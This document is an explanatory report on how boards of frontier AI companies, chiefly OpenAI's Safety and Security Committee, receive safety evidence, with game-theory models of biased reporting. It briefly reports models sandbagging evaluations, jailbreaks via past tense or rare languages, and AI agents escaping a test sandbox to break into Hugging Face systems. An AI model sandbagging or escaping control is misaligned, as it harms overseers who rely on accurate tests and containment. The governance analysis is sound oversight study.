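# How boards of frontier AI companies get the information they use in safety decisions

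## What does a board decide at a frontier AI company, and why does it depend on others for the facts?

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time. Executives run the company day to day. A board of directors, most of whom serve part-time, oversees the executives and can replace the chief executive. Some of the board's decisions are technical and high-stakes, such as whether to release or stop training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Directors cannot examine the models themselves, so they rely on what other people tell them.

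"Frontier model" also has a legal meaning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025) defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A model can therefore keep the legal label long after newer models surpass it.

### Directors, committees and executives

A board appoints the chief executive, approves large plans and checks how the executives are doing. It leaves the executives to hire staff, set budgets, choose what to train and bring products to market. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, says a board could, for example, replace a chief executive who repeatedly put profit ahead of safety, block a partnership with the military, or set up an ethics board. Some directors are also executives. The others, called non-executive directors, have the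 least direct view of the company.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors with a narrower job, such as reviewing the accounts or the company's risks. It can spend more time on its subject than the full board. Some committees only advise the board, while others decide on its behalf.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, suggests how to divide responsibility for safety (the text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). A board committee or other independent body oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how well they do it. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, tells the board whether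 the arrangement works. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar split. The reason for the split is that a person who gains from a launch should not be the only judge of whether it is safe.

### The safety decisions that can reach a board

Most frontier AI companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards each model capability requires and who decides. Most of the decisions described below arise under those rules.

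Release is the decision that outsiders see, and it can be limited in several ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, a company can release a model to a small group of users first, offer it only through an online service that the company controls, or forbid certain uses in the licence. A director who votes on a release is voting on one version of it, and ought to know which others the executives considered.

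Internal use of a new model starts before release and draws less attention. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review the evidence before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

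A board may also have to consider pausing development during training, before there is any product to withhold, because companies that sign the European code agree to continue developing a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' own safety frameworks and found that most used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development.

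Each of these choices means accepting the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Campos and colleagues want companies to set a maximum in advance. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US regulator has for decades set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated its own limit in this way, and all twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining one. A board that approves a release without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, but doesn't know what that level is.

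Last, a board may have to approve changes to the safety framework. A threshold changed this year affects every release decision next year. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change and their justification for it within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that, before that law, some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

Not all of this reaches the directors at every company. SB 53 does not specify who must make the release decision, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the frameworks who had final authority or a veto. They also scored only documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

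### One release, and what a director would need to know

Suppose a company has finished a new model and its executives want to start selling access next month. Under a common type of rule in its safety framework, the company must add stronger safeguards before release if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The executives believe the existing safeguards are enough. They ask a committee of directors for approval and send it a risk report, which contains evidence and arguments about how large the model's risks are.

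The directors would want to know what the model can do. The evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Evaluators may ask it exam-style questions, set it practical tasks, or measure how much better people do with its help than without. These tests may not give a clear yes or no. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 announced warning signs in new models, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a model over a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

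Knowing the result is not much use without knowing how likely the test was to find the capability if it was there. A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model has the dangerous capability, and d the chance that the test would detect it if so. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability anyway is

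p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that a model has the capability is 20% before testing. If a test finds nothing, that probability falls to about 1% when the test's detection rate d is 95%, but only to about 11% when d is 50%. The risk report could contain the sentence "we found no evidence of the capability" in both cases, and a director who does not ask about d cannot tell them apart.

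In practice nobody knows d exactly, and there is good reason to fear that it is lower than it looks. Models have underperformed on evaluations in experiments, a pattern researchers call sandbagging, and they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Good scores on standard tests can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. For reasons like these, the European code calls for companies to build in a safety margin in case tests fail to draw out everything a model can do.

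A director needs measurements of a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and sometimes by writing it in a language that was rare in the training data. How many such weaknesses a company finds depends on who looks for them, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model has during the test. Campos and colleagues propose pairing the threshold for capability with a separate threshold for safeguards, because a more dangerous model needs better safeguards to stay within the same risk limit.

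The people who did the work behind the risk report may not all agree with its conclusion. The frameworks often define thresholds with words like "severe" and no measurable condition, so two competent evaluators can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evaluators disagreed, the directors should hear about it, including what each side thinks would settle it.

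The hardest information for a board to get is an account of what nobody tested. Evaluators cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside the known categories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Developers take the openings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, let the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehavior. They can then forecast how often the model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release. Over several releases, a board could use these comparisons to learn how far to trust its own company's predictions. The method is weakest where models use tools, since the testers may have to rebuild the outside systems that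 the model would have acted on. It also cannot cover uses that nobody has tried yet, because old conversations don't contain them.

### Why directors cannot find this out alone

Non-executive directors work part-time, so they have little time to review the evidence themselves, and Schuett notes that they depend heavily on information from the executives. There is a lot of evidence for even a single model. Under the European code, a company's report to the regulator has to include all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how the evaluators scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Somebody has to summarize this material before a committee can use it.

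More time would help directors only somewhat, because the subject is hard even for specialists. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads a model to a particular output, and they cannot yet reliably estimate the chance that a system will avoid a specific harm. A director with a technical background will ask better questions, but some of those questions don't have answers yet.

A director who doubts a risk report also cannot easily get a second opinion from outside the company. The report is confidential, so the director cannot simply show it to a scientist friend, and few outsiders will have used the unreleased model. An independent laboratory cannot repeat the work from scratch either, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

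The board therefore has to rely on managers for the facts, an old problem that AI companies share with every other company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* observes that nominally independent directors often depend on management for information about what they are meant to assess, including management's own performance. In the release above, the executives who want to launch the model also supply the case for launching it. They may be sincere, but the directors have no easy way to check that case.

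Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards* (Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan, 2017) cites research suggesting that the gap is what makes non-executive directors effective. The gap can help, because a director who does not already know the answer has to ask for an explanation, and managers sometimes discover flaws in a plan while explaining it. But this works only if directors know enough to notice a poor answer, and they often will not know enough about the questions in a risk report.

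Directors cannot review everything a company produces, so a person or team has to choose what reaches them. This choice gives that gatekeeper power. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, treat the chief executive as the gatekeeper and argue that a board with other managers on it hears from more than one insider. They found that chief executives had lower pay and less influence when insiders made up a larger share of the board, though this association weakened as the number of insiders grew. These are correlations with pay and influence, so they support the idea of a second source but do not show that it leads to safer decisions. In an AI company, the gatekeeper could as easily be the head of a safety team or whoever writes the summary for the board.

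### How a fact fails to reach the board

Suppose the safeguards on the model awaiting release fail when a user writes in one uncommon language, and the directors approve the release without knowing this. This could have happened in three different ways.

The fact may have been undetected, meaning that nobody in the company had noticed it. Perhaps no one tried that language, or two teams each assumed that the other had. Schuett describes this kind of gap in coverage, though he concedes that there is no public data on how much such gaps contribute to AI incidents. Different people may also have known parts of the fact and never put them together. The European code gives this as a reason to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the company learns of the incident. Greater candour does not help with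 an undetected fact, because executives can honestly tell a director that they are not holding anything back.

Or the fact may have been unreported, meaning that someone below the board knew it but it did not reach the board. An evaluator may have found the hole and logged it, and a manager may have judged it minor or expected a fix before launch. This can happen without anyone meaning to hide anything. Schuett relays a criticism of risk management in other industries that also applies here: people whose job is to check a team's work may not realise that they see only what the team chooses to show them. More testing does not solve this problem, because the company already has the result and the board lacks another way to get it.

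The remaining possibility is that the fact reached the directors in a form that misled them. For example, they might have read in the risk report that the safeguards blocked 98% of harmful requests. That could be a correct average over all the tests even if the safeguards blocked almost nothing in one language. A second route to the board helps here only if the person using it has seen the results behind the average.

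These failures look the same to the board. The directors have a document that recommends release and mentions no serious problem, which is also what they would have if the model were safe. To learn which failure occurred, someone has to find out who in the company first knew the fact and where it stopped being passed on, and the records needed for this are seldom public.

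## How does a safety finding reach the board at each company?

OpenAI has published enough of its procedures for an outsider to follow a safety finding from the test to the directors. The finding goes to an internal group of advisers and then to the chief executive, who decides what to do. A committee of directors can overrule the chief executive, but it relies largely on executives to tell it what the tests found. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have their own procedures, which may differ from OpenAI's and which this account does not cover.

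### The people between the test and the directors

Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The Foundation and the company have separate boards with almost the same members. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and can hold back a model release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. As of September 2026 he was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

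OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the safety evidence and makes recommendations to the company's "leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee.

### From test result to chief executive

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, someone first has to decide whether a model needs review. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and big changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them. It also covers systems that act on their own inside the company, if they are a large step beyond earlier ones. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. If it decides that a model falls outside the framework, nobody has to write the reports described below.

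Evaluators then run automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that safety training does not hide what the model can do. For each test, OpenAI has set a score in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how they are interpreted.

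The passage that creates this report does not specify who writes it. In an earlier beta version of the framework, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for this work. The team ran evaluations and summarized the latest evidence in regular reports to the SAG. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

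The SAG reads the Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. That evidence can come from what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might involve experts attacking the model by hand or an outside laboratory running a study. The SAG can also seek an independent expert opinion but isn't required to.

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and it needs them during development too. For models that need safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations of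 the information. The failure in the earlier example, where safeguards don't work in one uncommon language, ought to appear in this report.

The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or proposes different conditions. When it judges the risk, it also considers whether other companies' models already pose the same danger. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. A director who reads that the remaining risk is acceptable would therefore want to ask whether that judgment depends on a competitor's actions.

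At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

This makes clear who is responsible for a release. It also means that the people who judge the evidence depend on the person they advise for reappointment. If the SAG advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead anyway, nothing in the framework's appendix on decision-making would require anyone to tell the SSC. The SSC could ask for the record OpenAI keeps of the SAG's decisions and reasoning.

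### What the SSC receives

On paper, the SSC has a stronger right to request information than to receive it unasked. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not list any document that must go to the SSC before a release. It is more specific about employees, who can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive.

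An older OpenAI commitment fills part of this gap. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and the results of post-release monitoring. Both the briefings and the reports come through management.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised the SSC "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which is the closest thing to a second source of information in its published procedures. The value of these meetings depends on details the announcement omits, such as who picks the representatives and whether an executive attends. A safety researcher who disagrees with a launch will probably speak more freely if the executive who wants the launch is not in the room.

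OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This record would also be useful to directors, who could check later whether any of those conditions had occurred. The framework does not require OpenAI to give the record to the SSC.

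Safety findings can emerge quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent risks, under which the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no deadline for telling the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members are all part-time directors.

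### When the finding is an accident

The route above begins with a planned test of a model. Some of the most important findings begin when something goes wrong, and much less has been published about how those reach the board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's incident response plan. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. They judge how serious it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then investigate, contain the damage and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The outline does not mention the SSC or any board.

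This gap mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the events that preceded the attack. OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it was not required. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, days before the attack.

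Each of these decisions was about whether to keep testing, but the briefings that OpenAI promised the SSC in 2024 were about major releases. There is no public information on whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident, but that doesn't show whether the directors had a chance to prevent the harm.

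California has since sued both the Foundation and the commercial company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a director could not assume that staff were following the written procedure.

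### How the SSC got its powers

OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). The committee began as an advisory body and spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security processes. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By the time of this change, it had reviewed the evaluation results for the model o1, which OpenAI launched the same month.

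OpenAI granted those powers and could in principle have taken them back until it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the restructuring on conditions. California's attorney general set out its conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, and Delaware's set out similar ones in a statement.

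According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements give the SSC a contractual right to approve the commercial company's actions on safety and security. Delaware News (2025) reports that the SSC can require changes to reduce risk, and can halt a release even when the risk thresholds would allow it. The directors can stop a model because they think the safety framework's threshold is set at the wrong level or because they don't trust the test, without having to show that the chief executive broke the framework.

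The agreements also let Kolter, the SSC's chair, attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given on safety and security.

Kolter's right to observe the commercial company's board meetings protects the SSC if executives tell that board about a risk but leave out the nonprofit's committee. It helps less if an evaluator's warning stops at the SAG or the chief executive, because the board does not have the warning and Kolter cannot learn of it by sitting in on meetings. The right is also less valuable because the boards overlap, so the SSC's other members may already sit on the board that Kolter observes.

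Another condition requires the commercial company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the SSC has dedicated staff, and the agreement governing this support is not public. The attorneys general also required that, by late October 2026, the nonprofit's board have a second director who serves only on that board. OpenAI had not named one when the critics wrote in September.

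The scope of the approval right is unclear because the contract that grants it is unpublished and OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security matter. The release of a new model clearly counts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC must also approve a risky training run or the decision to resume an evaluation after a server crash.

### Has the SSC ever stopped anything?

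Kolter testified on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused a delay, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

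So the SSC does more than receive briefings, but it is difficult to conclude much else. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and he did not say publicly which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or why. Without knowing how many releases the SSC reviewed, an outsider can't tell whether two formal requests is a lot.

The SSC's requests for more data suggest that the information it first received was sometimes not enough, and that the directors noticed. They also suggest that a committee can slow a release without a confrontation by not finishing its review. But directors ask for more data only when they notice that something is missing, and they have no reason to ask if they are shown a misleading average.

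### Which rules are in force?

The Preparedness Framework described here is the April 2025 version, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It still appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI has said it is replacing the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new one after the Hugging Face incident.

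The old text of the framework predates OpenAI's restructuring, so it describes a single board and leaves out the SSC's power under the 2025 agreements to halt a release that the thresholds allow. It also says that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. As Not For Private Gain points out, the company then classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without having done so. For the first model in that class, the SSC had no published standard for adequate safeguards to check the executives' proposals against.

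Later statements suggest what OpenAI may change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would create a document at the stage where the current route to the board is weakest, but the document would help the directors only if someone had to send it to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's determinations may be reviewed with the SAG and that the SSC oversees them.

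When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer framework refers readers to the older one's appendix for detail on who decides about deployment. The critics note that OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 for breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But only the Preparedness Framework sets out the SAG's main duties, so it isn't clear that bypassing the SAG would carry the same legal risk.

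The newer framework also involves the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. Its directors oversee the models' risks for EU purposes, and they too depend on information from elsewhere in the group. The only thing OpenAI specifically promises in the framework to show them is a material change to the framework itself.

The SSC's role in changing the rules seems to have shrunk, at least on paper. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve a new integrated safety framework. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides through the usual process. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI's lawyers manage updates and the company presents material ones to the SSC "for oversight". The approval right from the 2025 agreements may still cover such changes, but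 that again depends on the unpublished contract.

### Comparing the routes

The table has separate rows for a release, an accident and a rule change at OpenAI because the routes differ so much that a single entry would be misleading. The same columns would suit other companies, but Anthropic would need an extra one for what its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) learns, because the trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors.

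| Matter at OpenAI | Who prepares the evidence | Who summarizes it | Who decides | Second route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Evaluators run the tests; the framework does not name the authors of the reports | The SAG for leadership; leadership for the SSC | The chief executive or a designate; the SSC can halt the release | Partial: the SSC has regular contact with safety and security teams, on terms that are not public |
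| Responding to a safety incident | Response teams | Not specified | Not specified | None in the published outline of the incident plan |
| Changing the *Frontier Governance Framework* | The SAG, senior safety, security and legal staff, or executives propose changes | The legal department manages the process | Not specified; the SSC and the Irish board see material changes | Partial: OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days |

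## Why can one source mislead a board without lying?

A risk report can steer directors towards a decision even if every sentence in it is true. The executives who prepared it may have described a finding loosely, left out a bad result, or run a test that was unlikely to find a problem. Economists have worked out how far each of these can shift a decision, including when the decision maker knows the source is biased.

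Frechette (2017) sorts theories of communication by whether the listener can verify a report and whether the speaker commits to a way of reporting before learning the facts. A board has some influence over both, because it can ask for the raw results and agree on the tests before anyone runs them.

### Vague reports

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows a fact and a decision maker who has only the adviser's word for it. Their interests differ somewhat. In equilibrium, when each responds as well as possible to the other, the adviser divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

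Suppose the risk from a new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only a manager knows it. The directors choose how strong the safeguards should be and want the strength to equal the risk. The manager, who has to pay for the safeguards, wants it to be 0.1 below the risk. If the directors believed exact figures, the manager would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4. The directors can work this out, so they don't believe exact figures.

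They can believe "low" or "high", if the line between the two is in the right place. Call the line t. Directors who hear "low" choose the middle of the low range, t/2, and directors who hear "high" choose (1 + t)/2. A manager whose model is exactly on the line must be equally happy with either, so the strength that manager wants, t − 0.1, has to be halfway between them:

t − 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.7.

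"Low" covers every risk up to 0.7, so a model with a risk of 0.65 gets the same description as one with a risk of 0.05, and the directors set safeguards of 0.35 for both. The manager has told the truth, and the directors know how broad the word is, but they can't get a more precise description.

The reports get vaguer as the gap g between what the two sides want grows. The greatest possible number of ranges is the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/g). A gap of 0.02 allows five ranges and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more there is only one range, so the report contains no information.

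A safety framework can help by defining thresholds in advance as measurable results, so that the manager no longer decides where "low" ends. If the framework relies on words like "severe" instead, whoever writes the report still has that choice.

### Missing results

Directors can learn more when they can check the evidence. Another group of theories assumes that a source can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these theories to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Under this assumption, a sceptical listener may learn everything that a single biased source knows.

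Suppose a test of a model's safeguards gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the manager can show the directors the score or keep quiet. If the directors assumed that a quiet manager's score was 50, the average, every manager with a higher score would show it. The managers who still kept quiet would average 25, so those with scores between 25 and 50 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only a manager with a score of zero has nothing to gain by showing it. Managers will therefore rarely withhold scores from directors who assume the worst when a manager keeps quiet.

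Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker who thinks strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the source wants may not need competing sources. Without that knowledge, even competing sources are not generally enough, though they can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

Directors of an AI company can usually guess what the executives want. They are much less likely to know which results should exist. Take the earlier example of safeguards that fail in one uncommon language. Suppose the safeguards work in that language for 97% of models, and staff have time to test it for only half of all models. The manager reports good results and leaves out bad ones. Silence then has two main explanations: the safeguards work but nobody tested them (48.5% of all cases), or the safeguards fail (3%). The directors'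 confidence after hearing nothing is

0.485 / (0.485 + 0.03) ≈ 94%.

A board that requires 90% confidence would approve all of these models, including the ones that the manager knows failed. If the directors had known that staff ran the test, they could have inferred the failure from the manager's silence. A complete list of the tests that staff ran would therefore help a board even without the results, as long as someone other than the manager can confirm that it is complete.

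### Choosing the test

A manager who can neither hide a result nor blur it can still choose what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. With a perfect investigation, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead picks one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

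The same arithmetic applies to releasing a model. Suppose that 70% of new models are safe and that the board approves a release when it is at least 90% confident. Without a test it would approve nothing, and with a perfect test it would approve 70% of models. Management wants as many approvals as possible. It chooses a test that passes every safe model and some share u of the unsafe ones, and the board knows u. After a pass, the board's confidence is

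0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3u).

The share of approved models that are safe is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3u), where u is the test's miss rate, the share of unsafe models that pass. For this to be at least 0.9, the denominator can be at most 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778, so u can be at most about 26%. If management picks a test with that miss rate, the board approves about 778 of every 1,000 models, 700 safe and 78 unsafe. About one approved model in ten is therefore unsafe, even though every report was true.

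The directors got the 90% confidence they asked for, but the test did them no good. If 90% is their break-even point, one unsafe release does as much harm as nine safe releases do good, so the benefit of the 700 safe releases cancels the harm from the 78 unsafe ones, apart from rounding. By their own standards, the directors would have done as well to reject every model. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the source has chosen the best test for its own purposes and the decision maker is still uncertain, the decision maker is indifferent between two actions.

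A board could do better by committing in advance to a stricter rule. If it required 99% confidence that a model is safe, management would have to find a test that missed only about 2.4% of unsafe models, and the board would approve about 7 unsafe models per 1,000. The rule would be hard to stick to, because a director who privately thinks 90% confidence is enough will be tempted to make an exception when the evidence supports 95%.

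The example assumes that the directors know the test's true miss rate, which a real board may not. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision makers who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. If the directors believe the miss rate is 26% when it is really 50%, they will be about 90% confident when the evidence supports only about 82% (0.7/0.85).

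### Adding an independent test

The obvious remedy is a test that management doesn't control. Suppose an outside evaluator's test passes every safe model and catches half of the unsafe ones, and that its misses are unrelated to those of management's test. Of the 78 unsafe models that pass management's test, only 39 now pass both. The board's confidence after two passes rises to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26 × 0.5) ≈ 95%.

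But management may see this coming. The board still approves at 90%, so management can afford to loosen its own test until

0.3 × u × 0.5 ≈ 0.078, which gives u ≈ 52%.

Management's test now passes 156 of the 300 unsafe models. The evaluator catches 78 of those 156, and the other 78 get through, as many as before the board hired the evaluator. The board's confidence is back to 90%.

More generally, let c be the share of unsafe models that the independent test catches. Management can cancel out the test's effect by raising u until u(1 − c) is back to 26%. The pass rate u cannot exceed 100%, so this is possible only if 1 − c is at least 26%. The independent test therefore improves the outcome only if it catches more than about 74% of unsafe models.

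| Tests the board relies on | Unsafe models that pass management's test | Models approved per 1,000 | Unsafe models approved per 1,000 | Confidence on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect test | 0% | 700 | 0 | 100% |
| Management's test alone | 26% | 778 | 78 | 90% |
| Adding a test that catches 50%; management does not react | 26% | 739 | 39 | 95% |
| Adding a test that catches 50%; management loosens its test | 52% | 778 | 78 | 90% |
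| Adding a test that catches 90%; management loosens its test | 100% | 730 | 30 | 96% |

In the last row, management's test passes everything, so it gives the board no information. The board is better off than before, but it still has only one useful source.

A real management team wouldn't tune a test this precisely, and might not loosen it on purpose. Staff who know that an outside laboratory will also examine the model could spend less time attacking it themselves. The board can limit this by setting a minimum standard for the company's own tests, or by making management settle on its tests before learning what the evaluator will do. If the two tests tend to miss the same models, the independent test adds less than the table suggests, even when management does not react.

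### Why a strict board may hear less

So far the board's character has made no difference to what management knows or says. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that it should. A board both advises the chief executive and supervises them. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the directors what they need to overrule the executives' plans. Chief executives dislike that, partly because it weakens their authority. In simplified form, the chief executive shares information if

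value of better advice ≥ extra chance of being overruled × cost of being overruled.

Suppose a chief executive gains 3 from better advice and loses 20 if overruled. If sharing information makes a friendly board 10 percentage points more likely to overrule, the expected loss is 2, so the chief executive shares it. With a strict board, the increase is 20 points and the expected loss is 4, so the chief executive withholds it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may sometimes do better with a less independent board, because a strict board can't supervise well without information.

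Adams and Ferreira mostly set aside the possibility that a board could punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. That assumption fits an AI company well, but their account of advice fits less well. If directors have little to contribute on, say, biological weapons risk, the chief executive loses little useful advice by keeping quiet. The chief executive may share more with a director who has the technical expertise to give better advice.

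The case for a friendly board also depends on how much directors can learn without the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira show that when the chief executive is nearly always the only one with the facts, shareholders never do best by choosing a board that the chief executive won't talk to. When directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts themselves, a strict board can be the better choice even if the chief executive tells it nothing. This is an argument for giving directors their own sources before asking them to be tougher. The case also depends on whose interests the board serves, because Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, while an unsafe model can harm people who own no shares.

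Another option is to separate advising from supervising. In some European countries, companies have one board that manages and another that supervises, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can play part of the supervisory role in a company with a single board. The chief executive can then be open with the advisers without giving the supervisors more information they could use against the executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is closer to a supervisor, since it can halt a release. If this theory is right, the SSC shouldn't expect executives to volunteer bad news, and a right to receive specific documents would help it more than a good relationship with them.

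### Rival advocates or one neutral adviser

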